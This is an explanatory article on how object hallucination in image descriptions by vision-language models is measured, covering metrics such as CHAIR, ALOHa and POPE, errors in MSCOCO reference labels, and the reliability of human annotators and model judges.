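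ALOHa then compares the lists by meaning. A text model called S-BERT turns each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two embeddings ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the picture shows a dog, an invented wolf should be penalized less than an invented potato. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955, finds the one-to-one pairing of description objects and reference objects with the highest total similarity. Each object's score is the similarity of its pair, and the description's score is the lowest of these. Petryk and colleagues chose the minimum so that several correct objects could not make up for an invented one.

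The Atomium description shows how this works. "Possibly" removes the scooter, and the prompt asks only for visible objects, so "Antwerp" probably drops out too. That leaves the Atomium, the bench and the dog. The reference again lacks the bench and contains the Atomium, the ticket booth and the trees. With invented similarities, and without the extra reference entries that ALOHa would add, the matrix is:

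| | Atomium | ticket booth | tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomium** | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **bench** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **dog** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The Atomium pairs with itself. For the other two there are two options:

> bench–booth and dog–tree: 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65
>
> bench–tree and dog–booth: 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50

The first option is chosen, so the bench scores 0.30, the dog 0.35, and the whole description 0.30. The bench scores lowest even though it is in the image. If the reference had included the bench, the bench would have scored 1.00 and the dog would correctly have scored lowest.

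Shortening the reference can raise the score of an unchanged description. Without the ticket booth, the reference contains only the tree, which can be matched to either the bench or the dog, but not both. The bench is matched to it at 0.40, the dog is unmatched and gets no score, and the description's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40. In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) criticise the one-to-one rule because it ignores leftover objects when the reference is short and matches unrelated objects when the reference is incomplete. In their example, it pairs "sunglasses" with "cell phone". They add that the rule favours short descriptions, which have fewer objects to match.

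An ALOHa score is a similarity, so changes in it are not comparable with changes in a rate. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (Basak, De and Desarkar, 2026) reports that correcting machine-written descriptions of drone photographs improved ALOHa by 6.1 percent and cut CHAIR's per-mention rate by 60.7 percent. Part of this gap probably arises because ALOHa uses the lowest score among a description's objects, so removing the worst object only raises the score to that of the next worst.

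### Three test sets, and whom they favour

To compare metrics, researchers need captions in which the wrong words are already known. One measure is localisation accuracy, the share of captions with an error in which the metric correctly identifies a wrong word. ALOHa is counted as correct if the object with the lowest score is a hallucination, and CHAIR if at least one of the objects it flags is.

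HAT (Hallucination Test) is the most realistic of the three sets that Petryk and colleagues used. It has 490 captions, 400 of them for testing, that four captioning systems wrote for MSCOCO images. Experts marked every unsupported word, after the team tried crowd workers and found their labels too poor. The other two sets, FOIL and nocaps-FOIL, take a correct human caption and replace one noun with a wrong one.

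Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, later ran their own method on all three sets. The method uses no reference. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text fit, to find the words that lower the score.

| Test set | Where the wrong words come from | CHAIR | ALOHa | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | mistakes by captioning systems | 6.7% | 20.3% | 34.8% |
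| FOIL | other MSCOCO object types | 79.0% | 40.0% | 83.6% |
| nocaps-FOIL | 600 object types from another dataset | 14.4% | 45.2% | 71.6% |

ALOHa scores three times as high as CHAIR on HAT, but both scores are low, partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs, numbers and positions, which neither metric can detect. The sample is also small. About a third of the 400 captions contain an error, so ALOHa's score corresponds to roughly 27 captions and CHAIR's to roughly 9. When Petryk and colleagues replaced ALOHa's embeddings with exact word matching, its accuracy fell only to 18.7 percent. Most of the gain over CHAIR therefore seems to come from better object extraction rather than the similarity scores.

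CHAIR clearly outperforms ALOHa on FOIL because of how the dataset was made. *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2017) paired MSCOCO object types from the same broad group, such as bicycle and motorcycle. It then replaced a word in a human caption with its partner if the image's MSCOCO labels did not include the partner. Every wrong word is therefore an MSCOCO type missing from the image's labels, which is almost exactly what CHAIR detects.

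Petryk and colleagues built nocaps-FOIL to remove this advantage. They used images and captions from nocaps, a dataset with many objects beyond the MSCOCO types, and drew the wrong words from 600 object types. They write that CHAIR can't detect any hallucinations there, but the 14.4 percent in the table comes from their own results. Even on the images with only MSCOCO objects, CHAIR reaches just 13.5 percent, probably because the wrong words still come from the 600 types.

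But nocaps-FOIL may favour ALOHa in turn. To choose a wrong word, Petryk and colleagues ranked the alternatives by their S-BERT similarity to the original. The closest ones were often synonyms, so they used the tenth on the list. This also removed the words that ALOHa would be most likely to confuse with the right one, because ALOHa uses S-BERT for its scores. The method of Nam and colleagues has a similar but smaller advantage on FOIL, because they set some of its parameters on FOIL's training data.

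A high score on a set of swapped words therefore means little unless we know which list the swaps came from. If the metric and the test share a vocabulary, the score mostly reflects that overlap. HAT avoids this problem because its errors come from real captioning systems, but it covers only MSCOCO photographs.

### What CHAIR's 5.88 measures

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach with a stronger model in *VALOR-EVAL*. GPT-4 extracts the objects from a description and matches them by meaning to a list people wrote for the image. The metric counts a broader term, such as "clothes" for a dress, as faithful. To compare the metric with CHAIR, they re-annotated 20 randomly chosen MSCOCO images and ran both metrics on descriptions from three models.

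For the descriptions by GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, CHAIR scored 5.88 and VALOR-EVAL 82.35. These look like hallucination rates, but they measure the metrics and not GPT-4V:

> score = (hallucinated objects the metric found − real objects it wrongly flagged) ÷ all hallucinated objects in the descriptions

A perfect metric scores 100 percent, and one with more wrong flags than correct ones scores below zero. Separately, CHAIR put GPT-4V's share of faithful objects at 79.3 percent and VALOR-EVAL put it at 69.7 percent, which correspond to hallucination rates of about 21 and 30 percent.

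The scores also seem to rest on very few objects. For GPT-4V, CHAIR scored 5.88 percent and VALOR-EVAL scored 82.35 percent, which match 1 in 17 and 14 in 17, so the model's descriptions probably contained 17 hallucinated objects. CHAIR may have found one of them and made no wrong flags, or found four and made three wrong flags, since the formula gives the same result for both. CHAIR's scores for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 were 11.11 and 30.00, which would fit 1 in 9 and 3 in 10. One more correct flag would have doubled CHAIR's 5.88, but VALOR-EVAL scored between 82 and 90 for all three models, so its lead is too large to be due to the small counts.

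### More words, more gaps

A wider vocabulary removes synonym errors and covers hallucinations that CHAIR ignores, but it also wrongly flags more objects that are in the image but missing from the reference. In hand checks by Ben-Kish and colleagues across the four captioning models, OpenCHAIR missed 2 of 199 hallucinated objects, while CHAIR missed 14 of 45. OpenCHAIR wrongly flagged 167 of 1,513 objects that were present (11 percent), compared with 8 of 1,667 (0.5 percent) for CHAIR.

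This comparison is imperfect because both the images and the references differ. CHAIR has five human captions and a set of object labels for each photograph, while OpenCHAIR has only one caption per image. More captions would probably help OpenCHAIR, but only up to a point, because annotators can search a photograph for 80 types of object but can't list everything that a description might correctly name.

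ALOHa has the same problem even with several human captions. In one HAT example, a system correctly described a cloudy sky that none of the references mentioned, and ALOHa scored it 0.45. Petryk and colleagues mark scores of 0.5 or below as likely hallucinations in their other examples, so by that threshold the sky would be wrongly flagged. They warn that the references must cover the important details of the image, and that with a single poor reference sentence ALOHa does worse than methods that compare the text with the image directly.

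Long descriptions raise the risk because they contain more correct details that are missing from the reference. Wysoczańska and colleagues tested ALOHa on a dataset whose human descriptions average 642 characters, about twelve times the length of an MSCOCO caption. Even with those descriptions as its reference, ALOHa agreed with human judgements only 48.6 percent of the time. Their own precision score, which needs no reference because it uses detection tools to check the image for each object, agreed 72.1 percent of the time.

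## Correcting the reference: POPE and RePOPE

Even a reference limited to 80 object types contains errors. Their effect on scores is well documented for POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a benchmark that uses the same MSCOCO labels as CHAIR. POPE asks a model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of scoring its descriptions. Researchers have corrected POPE's labels by hand and rescored models against the corrected labels.

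### How POPE works

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built POPE from 500 MSCOCO photographs, each with at least three labelled objects. There are six questions about each photograph. Three ask about labelled objects, so the expected answer is "yes". The other three ask about types that the labels lack, so the expected answer is "no". POPE has three versions, which choose the absent objects differently:

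- **Random:** any three types that the image's labels lack.
- **Popular:** the three most common types in the whole dataset that the image's labels lack.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent types that most often appear together with the labelled ones. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene.

Each version has 1,500 "yes" questions, which are the same in all three, and 1,500 "no" questions. Saying "yes" to an absent object is a false positive, and saying "no" to a present one is a false negative. The main score is F1:

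> F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 percent on POPE. This weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE, that it depends less on the wording of the prompt than CHAIR does. Across four wordings, LLaVA's per-mention CHAIR rate ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 percent, while its POPE score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95 percent of the questions with each wording, and a model that almost always answers "yes" will score close to 66.7 however the question is worded.

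Li and colleagues also compared the models' answers with their captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only 5 of them in its captions. It answered "yes" for 961 of the 1,034 objects it did mention. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the objects that models wrongly said were present also appeared in captions. A model might wrongly agree that a kitchen contains a refrigerator but never mention one unprompted, so a false-positive rate on POPE is not a hallucination rate for descriptions.

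### What two labellers found

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled all 500 images. Two people agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question:

| Original label | Version | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | all three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
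| No | average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from similar or related objects. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and parsley as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels came from objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear" or an airport vehicle as a "car". MSCOCO's annotators were inconsistent about both.

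The original labelling process may partly explain why "yes" labels were wrong more often. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* that eight annotators listed the object types in each image, to miss as few as possible. This approach tends to add false entries. Singh and colleagues also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the validation images, and in many of these pairs one object had two names, such as "chair" and "couch" for an armchair.

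An image can have up to 77 unlabelled types, so even the 0.3 percent error rate for randomly chosen absences would mean that about one image in four contains a type the labels miss. This estimate is rough because it rests on about five wrong labels.

### Changes in the rankings

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 open models against both sets of labels. The table shows five of them, with error counts averaged over the three versions:

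| Model | F1 and rank, POPE | F1 and rank, RePOPE | False positives, POPE → RePOPE | False negatives, POPE → RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 217 → 215 | 98 → 12 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 86 → 84 | 206 → 56 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) | 204 → 203 | 119 → 26 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 64 → 60 | 254 → 78 |
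| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) | 40 → 44 | 305 → 117 |

The rankings changed mainly because of false negatives. Ovis2-4B answers "yes" less readily than InternVL2.5-26B, and the original POPE labels counted many of its "no" answers as errors when they were correct or at least defensible. After the relabelling, Ovis2-4B had 150 fewer false negatives and InternVL2.5-26B had 86 fewer.

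The average number of false positives, the part of the score that measures hallucination, hardly changed for these models. Under both sets of labels, PaliGemma2-3B has the fewest false positives of all 17 models and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has the most. The change at the top of the table is therefore poor evidence that POPE had misjudged which models hallucinate least. Both rankings are also fragile at the top. Only 1.3 points separated first place from tenth under the original labels, and Ovis2-4B leads InternVL2.5-78B by 0.1 points under the new ones.

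### Why false positives nearly doubled on the random version

The averages don't show how the changes differed across the three versions. On the random version, false positives nearly doubled for most models. For InternVL2.5-26B, they rose from 60 to 111 on the random version but fell from 229 to 216 on the popular version and from 361 to 317 on the adversarial one.

About 140 of the "yes" questions shared by every version had wrong labels. RePOPE counts a model's "yes" to one of these questions as a false positive, where POPE counted it as a true positive. This adds the same number of false positives to each version.

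Corrections to "no" labels can offset some of that increase in false positives. If a model answered "yes" about an object wrongly labelled "no", such as a person behind glass, the correction turns its false positive into a true positive. Ambiguous cases are removed. The random version has only about 24 wrong or ambiguous "no" labels, compared with about 105 in the popular version and 143 in the adversarial one, so almost nothing offsets its new false positives. Neuhaus and Hein suggest that the random version's "no" questions have become too easy to measure hallucination reliably.

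### Label errors matter more when models make few mistakes

Averaged over POPE's three versions, 1.7 percent of the "no" labels, or about 77 of 4,500, are wrong because the object is in the image. Suppose a model correctly says "yes" to all 77 of these objects and wrongly says "yes" to 20 percent of the objects that are absent. It has about 885 real false positives, and POPE also counts the 77 correct answers as false positives, so 8 percent of the false positives it counts are wrong. A better model that says "yes" to only 1 percent of absent objects has about 44 real false positives. POPE still counts the same 77 correct answers against it, so 64 percent of its counted false positives are wrong.

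Real models also miss some of the objects that annotators missed, so the effect is usually smaller. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (*DASH*, 2025) checked the 137 cases in which the model PaliGemma answered "yes" and the POPE label was "no". The object was present in 25.5 percent of them and another 22.6 percent were ambiguous, so only about half were clearly hallucinations.

Label errors can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) had already corrected POPE's labels in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, while developing a method in which copies of a model debate each answer. With GPT-4o on the random version, debate cut wrong answers from 14.2 to 12.2 percent under the original labels, a relative reduction of 14 percent. Under the corrected labels, wrong answers fell from 8.8 to 5.5 percent, a relative reduction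 of 38 percent. The comparison is weaker because the people who corrected the labels were connected with the method.

Correcting POPE's labels does not make its easy questions harder, so Augustin and colleagues also built a new test, DASH-B. They searched a large collection of web images for pictures that led models to report absent objects, and used an object detector to filter out pictures that might contain the object. In one group of pictures, PaliGemma reported a leopard where there were only beads. For DASH-B they kept images that had led two other models to make the same kind of error, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. PaliGemma2-3B correctly answered "no" to 97.3 percent of POPE's "no" questions but only 40.9 percent of those in DASH-B. Because they chose the images for causing these errors, the 40.9 percent figure does not measure how often the model would hallucinate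 on ordinary photographs.

### Whether to drop ambiguous cases

RePOPE leaves ambiguous questions out of the score because neither answer is clearly right. If MSCOCO's annotators labelled some teddy bears "bear" but not others, a model's score on such questions depends on luck. HalDec-Bench similarly leaves out sentences labelled "unknown". Lin and colleagues also dropped ambiguous questions, including one about whether a table with only a bag on it is a "dining table".

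But dropping these questions can hide real differences between models. On the random version it removes 226 questions. Comparing the number of "yes" answers before and after removal shows that InternVL2.5-26B had said "yes" to 201 of them and Ovis2-4B to 156. The same counts give each model's F1 under three treatments:

| Ambiguous questions | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| dropped | 95.0% | 95.9% |
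| counted as "object present" | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| counted as "object absent" | 87.8% | 89.9% |

Model rankings depend on how borderline objects are labelled, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Dropping questions about these objects is reasonable for a headline score, but a paper should also report how often each model answered "yes" to them, because a model that accepts every borderline object will probably also name such objects in its descriptions.

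Removing questions also upsets the balance between "yes" and "no" labels. On the random version, about 207 of the removed questions were labeled "yes" and about 20 were labeled "no". Removal alone lowers the share of "yes" questions from 50 to 46.6 percent, and correcting the wrong labels lowers it to 41.8 percent. With both changes, a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 58.2 percent instead of 50, and one that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 58.9 percent instead of 66.7.

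For this reason, Neuhaus and Hein warn that accuracy on RePOPE should be interpreted with care. Precision and F1 need the same care because they also depend on the mix of questions. For comparing the two benchmarks, it is safer to use the share of present objects that a model affirms and the share of absent objects that it wrongly affirms, since neither depends on the mix.

Researchers have only partly adopted the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses them for the MSCOCO third of a 27,000-question version of POPE. The rest uses images from A-OKVQA and GQA, which Li and colleagues labelled with a segmentation program instead of human annotators. When they tried the program on MSCOCO images, MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial version was 62.7 percent, compared with 71.4 percent under the human labels. *Beyond Logits* (2026) also combines the three collections and does not mention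 the corrections.

### Errors in MSCOCO as a whole

Other projects have relabelled far more of MSCOCO than POPE's 500 images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators search all 5,000 validation images for every instance of the 80 object types, and at least 11 people then judged the type of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 40 percent, from 36,781 to 51,487. In a check of 600 images, experts found that the original labels missed 13.1 percent of visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1 percent.

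In this study, missing objects greatly outnumber wrong names, while RePOPE found more wrong "yes" labels than wrong "no" labels. These results are compatible because the two studies count different things. Penquitt and colleagues count every instance, so ten unlabelled bananas in a bowl are ten errors. A POPE question is only about whether the image contains a banana, so one labelled banana is enough to make "yes" correct. Many of the missing objects are also small or uncertain. Of the 16,219 found by comparison with the original labels, only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels tall and had a label probability of at least 80 percent.

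Penquitt and colleagues found that rankings of object detectors stayed largely stable under the new labels. The six detectors scored from 28.7 to 56.9 on the original labels, and the ranking changed only by two swaps between neighbours. The top models on POPE had much closer scores, so smaller changes could reorder them.

Using software to add the missing labels would be cheaper. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) added more than 200,000 labels for small objects to MSCOCO without manual relabelling. But the software and the model under test may make the same mistakes, in which case the metric would count a hallucinated object as correct.

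### Recording what annotators looked for

Another remedy is to score an absence only if annotators have checked it, as the image dataset LVIS does. To confirm absences for an object type, Gupta and colleagues took random images not already labelled with that type and asked up to five annotators whether it appeared. A single "yes" was enough to reject the image. This strict rule suits cases like the person behind glass, whom one careful annotator may notice and four others miss. They continued until the confirmed absences for each type covered 1 percent of the dataset.

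LVIS also accounts for incomplete labels. In about 9 percent of cases where an object type is present, annotators judged that some instances were still unlabeled, often in crowds. In those cases, the evaluation ignores any extra instances that a system reports.

Open Images, a collection of 9.2 million photographs, has a much longer list of 19,794 labels. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes how image classifiers proposed labels and people accepted or rejected them. Accepted labels count as present, rejected labels count as absent, and all others are unknown. The rejected labels are useful for testing hallucination because many of them are errors that a classifier has already made, but they may reflect the weaknesses of those particular classifiers.

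If annotators had checked the Atomium photograph for dogs but not for benches, a metric could count "dog" as hallucinated and leave "bench" unscored instead of wrongly flagging it.

The drawback is that many mentions go unscored. A validation image in Open Images has on average 8.8 labels confirmed present and 4.5 confirmed absent, together less than 0.1 percent of the possible labels. POPE could avoid the problem by asking only about checked types, but a free description can name anything. If it mentions a corkscrew that isn't there, the error is counted only if someone had checked the image for corkscrews.

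## Human labels and the model judges tested against them

Annotators who compare a description with its image do not need a list of object types, because a person can check a photograph for a corkscrew as easily as for a dog. But their labels apply only to the descriptions they read, and a system writes new descriptions after it is changed. Researchers therefore often test model judges against human labels, then use the judges to score new descriptions.

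### The labels in HalDec-Bench

Saito and colleagues built HalDec-Bench to test such judges. Ten vision-language models described images from MSCOCO and from CC12M, a large collection of web images. Six of the models described about 2,000 images each, and the other four about 500 each. Annotators labelled 93,180 sentences from these descriptions as correct or incorrect, not counting those they marked "unknown". Annotators also checked written prompts against the pictures that five image generators made from them, which added 11,157 labelled sentences, for a total of about 104,300.

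Crowd workers had done badly on HAT, but Saito and colleagues used them anyway, under close supervision:

1. Five annotators labelled 100 images as a trial, and the researchers gave no further work to those who did badly.
2. The remaining annotators each labelled 1,000 to 2,000 images. The researchers checked the work after every 200 or so and sent back anything below standard.
3. The researchers combined the votes, giving more weight to the annotators they trusted most.
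4. If one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked a sentence as incorrect, the researchers examined it themselves. They also settled the ambiguous cases.

The last step corrects wrong flags better than missed errors, because only sentences that at least one annotator flagged get a second look. Some hallucinations probably remain among the sentences labeled correct, so the true hallucination rates may be a little higher than the published ones.

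As a final check, the researchers re-examined 539 sentences from 100 images and found 97 percent of the labels correct, which leaves about 16 wrong. They were checking their own work, and they do not say how many of the wrong labels were missed errors.

The table gives the results for five of the captioning models. ShareGPT is an open model from 2023. The last column is the rate multiplied by the average number of sentences.

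| Captioning model | Sentences labelled | Incorrect | Sentences per description | Incorrect sentences per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,228 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 2,483 | 7.6% | 5.0 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 12,790 | 8.2% | 6.4 | 0.52 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 14,800 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 1.10 |
| ShareGPT | 17,610 | 26.6% | 8.8 | 2.34 |

GPT-5's rate is about a quarter of ShareGPT's per sentence but only an eighth per description, because GPT-5 writes half as many sentences. Its 6.5 percent corresponds to about 145 incorrect sentences, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could therefore be chance. (One passage of the paper gives Gemini-3-Pro 6.5 percent, but the paper's own table implies 7.6.)

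The 3 percent error rate in the labels also matters more for the better models. If the rate were the same for every model, about 67 of the labels on GPT-5's sentences would be wrong, which is nearly half the number of its sentences marked incorrect. For ShareGPT, the number of wrong labels would be about a ninth of the number of sentences marked incorrect.

### One sentence with two errors

Saito and colleagues chose the sentence as their main unit because annotators disagree more about where an error begins and ends than about whether a sentence contains one. The drawback is that a sentence with one error counts the same as a sentence with three.

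Suppose a model describes the Atomium photograph in two sentences:

> In front of the Atomium in Antwerp are a bench and a dog. It is a clear day.

The first sentence has two errors, "Antwerp" and "dog". A changed system drops the dog and writes "In front of the Atomium in Antwerp is a bench. It is a clear day." How much this improves the score depends on the unit being counted. A segment here is a phrase such as "a bench and a dog", and the last row counts only the words that need to change.

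| Unit | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0% |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0% |
| Segment | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 50% |
| Entity or object mention | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 33% |
| Word | 2 of 18 (11%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 40% |

Punctuation can also change the share of sentences counted as wrong. If the model had put the city and the dog in separate sentences, two of three sentences would have been wrong instead of one of two, even though the claims are the same.

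Smaller units give more detail, but annotators have to agree on where an error starts and stops. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark only the characters that had to be edited or deleted to correct the answer. One answer in their dataset, SHEEP, describes a black sheep grazing with its head down. One annotator marked four short spans in it, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the entire answer as one span. The three still agree completely at the sentence level, because each marked something in both sentences.

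Even the simpler question of whether an answer contains any hallucination divided the annotators. Mickus and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. With two possible verdicts, this version of alpha converts directly:

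> share of pairs that agree = (1 + alpha) ÷ 2

Two annotators therefore agreed on about 70 percent of the random answers and just under 80 percent of the human-written ones. Agreement was lower for French (0.32) than for Chinese (0.50), although annotators followed the same guidelines. Ordinary descriptions may be easier to label, because many of these images show odd things, such as three-legged cats, and many of the questions have false premises.

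Annotators agreed less on exactly which text to mark. For answers that a model had preselected to include more kinds of error, the characters marked by both of two annotators averaged 42 percent of those marked by either. The average fell to 31 percent when a match also required the same error type.

### Minimal corrections and their price

Another way to find the wrong words is to have someone correct them. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro describe 1,000 images in about 200 words each. Annotators from a hired company fixed the errors but kept the rest of the wording, and a program compared the two versions to find the changed words.

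The company charged 17 yuan for a description that contained an error and 12 yuan for one that did not. The higher price was meant to reward careful checking, but it also gave annotators a reason to mark borderline cases as errors. Annotators checked one another's work, and Wang and colleagues sent back any batch that scored below 97 percent on their acceptance check. By their counts, 626 of the 1,000 descriptions contained an error, so the labels cost roughly 15,000 yuan.

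Those descriptions contain 1,724 separate errors, an average of 1.7 per description, or about one every 117 words. Overall, 63 percent of the descriptions have at least one error. The share is 26 percent for nature photographs and 90 percent for film posters.

Named entities raise a further problem for word counts, because a name can be several words long. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) had 211 crowd workers mark wrong words in 6,854 descriptions by twelve models and sort the errors into six types, one of which covers named entities. The supplement's instructions give the example of a picture of Bill Gates captioned "Steve Jobs with his family", where the annotator should select "Steve Jobs".

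Named entities made up 4.6 percent of the errors. They averaged 3.0 words, compared with 1.5 for a wrong object and 1.3 for a wrong colour or other attribute. If each type is weighted by its average length, named entities account for about 9 percent of all wrong words. Counting wrong words instead of errors therefore roughly doubles the weight of named entities, while counting each entity once gives "Antwerp" and "the John F. Kennedy Center" equal weight.

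### What annotators cannot settle from the image

Annotators cannot tell from the image whether a claim about a smell or a tiny object is true. Whether they can check the name of a building depends on what each annotator knows.

An annotator's lack of knowledge can lower the measured hallucination rate under the HalDec-Bench rules and raise it under the SHEEP rules. For example, an annotator who has never heard of the Atomium might read "This is the Atomium in Antwerp", which names the wrong city. Under the HalDec-Bench rules, the natural label is "unknown", which removes the sentence from the count, so the error is missed. The SHEEP rules treat a factual claim that the image cannot verify as a hallucination, so the annotator would rightly mark "Antwerp" but would probably also wrongly mark "Atomium".

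These projects mostly avoid questions that would take a web search to settle. Mickus and colleagues told the people writing deliberate mistakes that annotators should be able to find them without searching. Wang and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe only visible, verifiable facts. Both rules make the labels more reliable, but they exclude many of the errors that matter for named entities.

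ZINA includes false names, but its crowd workers came from a broad online population with no restriction on background. A worker who doesn't recognise Bill Gates in an image has no reason to mark "Steve Jobs" as an error. The 4.6 percent may therefore be too low, especially for less famous people and places.

### How well judges separate correct from incorrect sentences

Saito and colleagues tested 21 models as judges on HalDec-Bench. Most received the image and one sentence, and returned a score from 0 (wrong) to 100 (correct). The researchers computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. They report it out of 100, so random guessing scores 50.

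In the table, the columns show which model wrote the sentences. The average covers eight captioning models, including three not listed here.

| Judge | ShareGPT | Llama-4 (109B) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 80.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 | 70.6 |
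| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro has the best average, but it still ranks the incorrect sentence higher in about one pair out of five. This is a serious weakness for measuring a hallucination rate, because most sentences are correct. Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of correct sentences and catches 80 percent of incorrect ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 80. It would flag

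> GPT-5: 93.5% × 0.2 + 6.5% × 0.8 = 23.9% of sentences
>
> ShareGPT: 73.4% × 0.2 + 26.6% × 0.8 = 36.0% of sentences

More than three-quarters of the flags on GPT-5's sentences would be wrong. The true rates differ by a factor of four, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only 1.5. Correcting a rate for known judge errors can help, but those errors have to be measured on captions from the same model, because a judge's AUROC can vary by 30 points between captioning models.

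### Judges and their own mistakes

GPT-4o scores only 58.2 when judging its own sentences, but Gemini-3-Pro scores 80.7 on the same sentences, so the errors in them can be detected. Similarly, Llama-4 (109B) scores 59.9 on its own sentences, while Gemini-3-Pro scores 83.0 on them. A model that misreads a picture while describing it will probably misread it again while judging the description.

Gemini-3-Pro's AUROC of 54.2 on its own sentences is harder to interpret. It scores between 75.8 and 87.4 on sentences from the other seven captioning models, but every judge does badly on Gemini-3-Pro's sentences. The best of the 21 judges scores 62.2, and the 20 other than Gemini-3-Pro average 54.9. The errors in these sentences may be subtle. With only about 190 errors, an AUROC near 50 also has a standard error of about two points, so 54.2 is hard to distinguish from guessing. Gemini-3-Pro probably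 does have trouble with its own errors, since it loses its usual lead over the other judges here, but most of the drop could come from the errors being hard for any judge to detect.

Whatever the cause, a judge that misses most of one captioning model's errors will make that model look better than its rivals. Mickus and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemma3, which rated its own answers as less likely to contain hallucinations than those of other models. Gemma3 was also the largest of the five models they tested, so those lower ratings may have been partly accurate.

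### A preference for opening sentences

Judges in HalDec-Bench gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a description, whether or not they were correct. The judges received each sentence alone, without its position in the description, so position itself could not have affected the scores. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences scored higher because they tend to give a general overview, such as "The image shows a busy street", and this kind of sentence is common in training data.

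This preference is partly reasonable, because every captioning model made fewer errors in opening sentences, and the models that described images made errors most often in the second to fourth sentences. But the judges also scored incorrect opening sentences higher than incorrect later ones. This is a particular risk for named entities, because a description of a landmark may well begin with its name. "This is the Atomium in Antwerp" seems like the kind of overview that judges tend to accept, although the Atomium is in Brussels.

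Plausible wording may also mislead model judges on sentences after the first. Saito and colleagues used Llama-4 (400B) to measure how likely the wording of each sentence was, pairing it with a random image to reduce the influence of the picture. Llama-4 assigned higher likelihood to incorrect sentences than to correct ones. If captioning models hallucinate partly because they write what usually goes with a scene, a judge built on a similar language model may accept the hallucination for the same reason. Llama-4 still judged ShareGPT's sentences well, so its verdicts cannot depend on plausibility alone.

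One example in DetailVerifyBench fits this explanation. Gemini-3-Pro described a screenshot of a Mac and listed the Safari browser among the icons at the bottom of the screen. Safari is normally there, but in this screenshot it was not, and most judges missed the error.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Real errors are expensive to label, so researchers often plant errors in correct text. Wang and colleagues did this with the corrected versions of their descriptions. One model inserted errors, a second model tried to spot them from the text alone, and the researchers removed any it caught. They repeated this with feedback, so that finding the remaining errors should require the image.

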